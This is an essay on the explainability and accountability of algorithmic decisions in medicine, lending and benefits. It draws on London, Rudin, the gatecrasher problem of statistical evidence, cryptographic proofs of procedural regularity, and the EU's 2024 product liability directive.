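In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They had good reason to use both, because patients improved.

Convincing explanations have led doctors to harm people. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were developing cancer and dying at a higher rate than the comparison group.

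London concludes that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful testing is a better basis for trust than explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless someone can show that its benefits outweigh the extra missed diagnoses. But he does not think good test scores alone should allow a hospital to use a black box. He would have regulators approve each tool for a specific task, after tests on varied data and a trial comparing it with ordinary care, and keep checking it afterwards.

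London also reinterprets the pneumonia model that associated asthma with a lower risk of death. The prediction was correct for asthma patients who received the usual aggressive treatment. It would have been dangerous only if a hospital had used it to decide who needed that treatment. He recommends restricting a tool to questions that can be answered from its data. That is good advice, but the researchers discovered the problem by reading a model rather than testing one.

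Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. This gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems, since an accurate tool doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* proposes keeping the black box and adding approximate explanations, because even these can make clinicians who work with AI more accurate. The *JAMA* experiment on hospital diagnosis offers little support for that benefit when the model is biased.

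London's argument is harder to apply to lending than to medicine. A doctor and a patient both want the patient to recover, but a lender wants profitable loans, so a tool can be very accurate for the lender's purpose and still treat an applicant badly.

### How much accuracy does a readable model give up?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful features, such as debts and missed payments, though she accepts that deep neural networks do much better on images. The first, third and fourth comparisons below come from her article.

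| Prediction | What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Credit default, in a 2018 contest run by the scoring company FICO | Interpretable models and black boxes with explanations | No difference |
| Default on Lending Club loans | An additive model with ten features and a black box | About equal |
| Reoffending in Broward County, Florida | Three rules and COMPAS | Similar error rates |
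| Failures in New York's electricity grid | Several algorithms on the same data | At most 1% apart |
| Death from pneumonia | A neural network and simpler models | Neural network more accurate |

The FICO result is the most relevant to a refused loan applicant, though it comes from only one dataset. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but one team won a prize for submitting an additive model that people could read directly.

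The COMPAS result is limited evidence because it doesn't measure what a court would lose by giving up a complex machine-learning model. Rudin points out that experts designed COMPAS without standard machine learning, and that people could probably read it if its developer published it. The comparison shows that a secret tool with more than 130 inputs did no better than predictions based on a few facts about age, sex and past offences. Rudin does cite other studies that found little difference between complex machine-learning models and simpler ones.

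The pneumonia result supports London's argument, but the accuracy gap between interpretable models and black boxes may not be permanent. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues reported that an additive model with some interactions between features predicted pneumonia deaths about as well as a random forest, a common kind of black box. In the electricity project, being able to read the models helped Rudin's team find errors in the data. Correcting those errors improved the predictions significantly, whereas the choice of algorithm had made a difference of at most 1%.

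Lenders have made different choices. Most banks in the European Central Bank's workshops preferred models built from decision trees, while SCHUFA has moved to a scorecard. Often nobody knows how much accuracy, if any, would be lost by using an interpretable model, because, according to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most people who use machine learning never try to build one.

Rudin suggests two possible rules. The stricter one would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would make anyone who introduces a black box report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. London could accept the stricter rule, since he objects only to giving up accuracy. He and Rudin would then disagree only about tasks where interpretable models really are less accurate, and the weaker rule would help to identify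 those tasks. But a company that wants to sell a black box has little reason to try hard to build an accurate interpretable model, so an auditor would need the data to repeat the comparison.

A tool's accuracy can also differ from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. COMPAS doesn't take into account how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who assumes that the score already includes it may give the crime too little weight. Inputs can also be wrong. If people get 1% of the answers on COMPAS forms wrong, more than half of the forms will contain at least one error. A fair test would therefore compare the final decisions that ordinary staff make with ordinary data.

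### Why 50.1 per cent is not enough

Lawyers hesitate to rely on statistics about groups even when the figures are correct. In the standard example, known as the gatecrasher, a stadium holds 1,000 spectators, of whom 501 did not pay. The organiser sues one of them, John, with no other evidence. John is 50.1% likely to have got in without paying, and a civil claimant usually has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. By that logic, the organiser should win against John and every other spectator, including the 499 who paid.

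Few lawyers accept this result. Enoch and Fisher observe in *Sense and "Sensitivity"* that courts often treat statistical evidence as inadmissible even when it is just as probative as evidence about the individual. In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) raise the probability of guilt by supposing that only ten of the 1,000 spectators bought tickets. Convicting John on that figure alone still seems wrong, although convicting him on a video with the same chance of error seems fine.

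The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that a finding of liability needs individualised evidence, meaning evidence with a suitable causal connection to the fact in dispute. A video that shows John climbing the fence does so because he climbed it, but the attendance figures have no such connection to what he did.

Enoch and colleagues reject the causal theory of knowledge behind Thomson's account and use a test called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive when the person would probably not have held it if it were false. If John had bought a ticket, the video would probably not show him on the fence, and the court would not find against him. The attendance figures would be almost the same, so a court that relied on them would still find against him.

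Enoch and colleagues do not think this alone justifies excluding statistical evidence. They ask readers to choose between two criminal justice systems for their children. One convicts only on evidence that meets a philosophical standard such as sensitivity, and the other convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose the second and regard choosing the first as a kind of fetishism. On this point they agree with London.

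Their argument for treating statistics with suspicion is about incentives, and it builds on one that the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico made about character evidence. Suppose John is standing outside the stadium, deciding whether to pay. If a court will rely on the attendance figures, his choice barely affects whether he is punished, so the threat of punishment gives him little reason not to climb the fence. But if the court will rely on a video, buying a ticket protects him.

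### Is a credit score like the gatecrasher's number?

A lender that refuses a loan is deciding which risks to take, not finding that the applicant has done anything wrong. Suppose one in five people with her score of 33 would default. The lender can sensibly refuse them all if one default costs it more than four good loans earn. But the refusal would be indefensible as a finding that she will default, because four out of five would have repaid. Enoch and colleagues suggest that using statistics may not be suspect at all in some decisions about allocating resources.

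Thomson's demand is also poorly suited to forecasts, because a default that hasn't happened cannot have caused any evidence. The same problem applies to a loan officer who predicts default without software.

The incentive account applies more easily, and it partly supports the score. If missed payments lower the applicant's score, she has a reason to pay on time. But the account counts against using features that her conduct doesn't affect, such as her neighbours' default rate.

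A benefits refusal can be much closer to the gatecrasher case. Suppose an agency refuses a claimant because a tool estimates, from her district and type of household, that she is 90% likely to have undeclared income. The agency is asserting a fact about her past, and it would refuse her even if she had declared everything, so claimants like her would have less reason to be honest. If the agency used the estimate only to choose whose bank records to check, and decided the case from those records, the objection would be much weaker. The Dutch ruling on SyRI shows that such a system can still violate privacy.

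Making a tool explainable would not answer the gatecrasher objection. The case against John takes one sentence to explain, and a readable scorecard relies on statistics about other people just as a neural network does. But someone can learn from an explanation what evidence she needs in reply. John can produce his ticket, and the claimant her bank statements, only if they know the case against them.

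### Testing outcomes and auditing decisions

An outcome test compares a tool's predictions with what later happened. An audit may also change the inputs or compare groups of people. Auditing is older than machine learning. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) cites a study by Ian Ayres of bargaining at car dealers, which found that women and minority buyers got worse prices than white men even when they used the same strategy. Audits let a regulator see results across many cases, which a letter to an individual cannot show.

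However, Kroll and colleagues say that testing software only from the outside is the least powerful way to understand it. One audit found that changing a user's stated gender changed which job adverts the user saw, but the researchers could not identify the cause. Testers may also miss faults that appear only in new conditions. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's illness. Such a model can test well at one hospital and fail at another with different equipment. This is a reason to test on several datasets, as London recommends.

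Lenders also can't tell from their records which refusals were mistaken, because they only find out whether the people they accept repay. A lender could collect the missing data by lending to a random sample of people who score below its pass mark, though it would lose money on some of them.

Even from this experiment, the refused applicant would learn only how often people with her score default, not whether her own file is correct. A published error rate may even make her complaint easier to dismiss. Enoch and colleagues note that when a statistic misleads, people tend to shrug and say "you win some, you lose some", whereas a mistaken eyewitness seems to require an explanation. A lender that expects some errors can likewise dismiss the one in her case as expected. If the lender had told her that she missed a payment in March and she proved that she hadn't, it would have to account for the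 mistake.

### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

Kroll and colleagues propose a way for a lender to prove that it applied one rule to everybody while keeping the rule secret. They call the goal procedural regularity: the lender fixes the rule before it knows whom the rule will affect, and then applies it consistently. For a credit score, the method would work like this:

1. Before taking applications, the lender publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model. This is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, which hides the contents but prevents the lender from changing them unnoticed.
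2. For each applicant, the lender publishes similar commitments to her data and her result.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that lets anyone verify that the sealed model, applied to the sealed data, gives the sealed result. The proof reveals none of the three.
4. If the applicant sues, a court can order the lender to open the envelopes.

The lender could no longer secretly replace its model after a complaint, or make an exception for a friend of the manager. The lender could also prove that the applicant would have got the same score if her recorded sex had been different. An explanation in words can't give her that certainty about her own case, and nor can an ordinary audit.

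Kroll and colleagues illustrate the method with the US diversity visa lottery, which awards up to 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Some applicants suspect that officials rig it, and programming errors caused the government to announce incorrect results for the 2012 lottery. The method suits a lottery well because someone who loses a fair draw has no further complaint. The loan applicant may still object to the lender's rule or to the data it used. As Kroll and colleagues acknowledge, applying a rule consistently does not make it a good rule. And if her file contains another person's missed payment, the lender can still prove that it applied the right model, even though the data was wrong.

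Such proofs also require a lot of computing. Researchers writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describe a system that can produce them for logistic regression, the kind of model behind many scorecards, but they still needed to reduce the computing it needs and extend it to larger models. The method is therefore easiest to use on models that people could read anyway if lenders published them.

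### Paying for harm without explaining it

Legislators can also make a company pay for harm its product causes, even if no one can explain why the product failed. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) does this for defective products, expressly including software. Member states must have national laws in place by 9 December 2026. The new rules cover products that companies put on the market or into service from that date, and the 1985 directive continues to govern earlier ones.

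An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The directive then deals with opacity in two stages. Suppose hospital software wrongly classifies a seriously ill patient as safe to go home, and she gets worse. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which is again a demand for plain language. If the developer does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the software was defective.

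Even if the developer discloses everything, the patient may be unable to prove her case. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court must then presume the defect or the link, though the developer can rebut the presumption. In the directive's recitals, the European Union gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and says that the claimant need not explain the AI system's specific characteristics. The developer therefore bears much of the risk of its model's opacity. A developer that can't explain what its model did may also find the presumption hard to rebut, so the directive gives developers a reason to build models they understand.

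None of this helps the refused loan applicant. The directive compensates people for death, personal injury, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. According to the recitals, purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not by themselves grounds for a claim. Medically recognised psychological harm counts, but even if the refusal made her ill, she would struggle to show that a credit score lacked the safety people expect. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money they lose. The directive leaves her rights under data protection law and national liability law unchanged.

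The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI under national fault rules, but later withdrew it. The Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the case for trying again in an interview, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are divided over the issue. One Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

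Unlike an exploded charger, a mistaken refusal is hard to spot because it looks exactly like a correct one. Before a court could make the lender compensate the applicant, it would have to know the lender's grounds for refusing her and decide whether they were acceptable. A scheme that paid a fixed sum to everyone refused would avoid the question, but it would also pay people whom the lender was right to refuse. The applicant would still not have the loan or know why she was refused.
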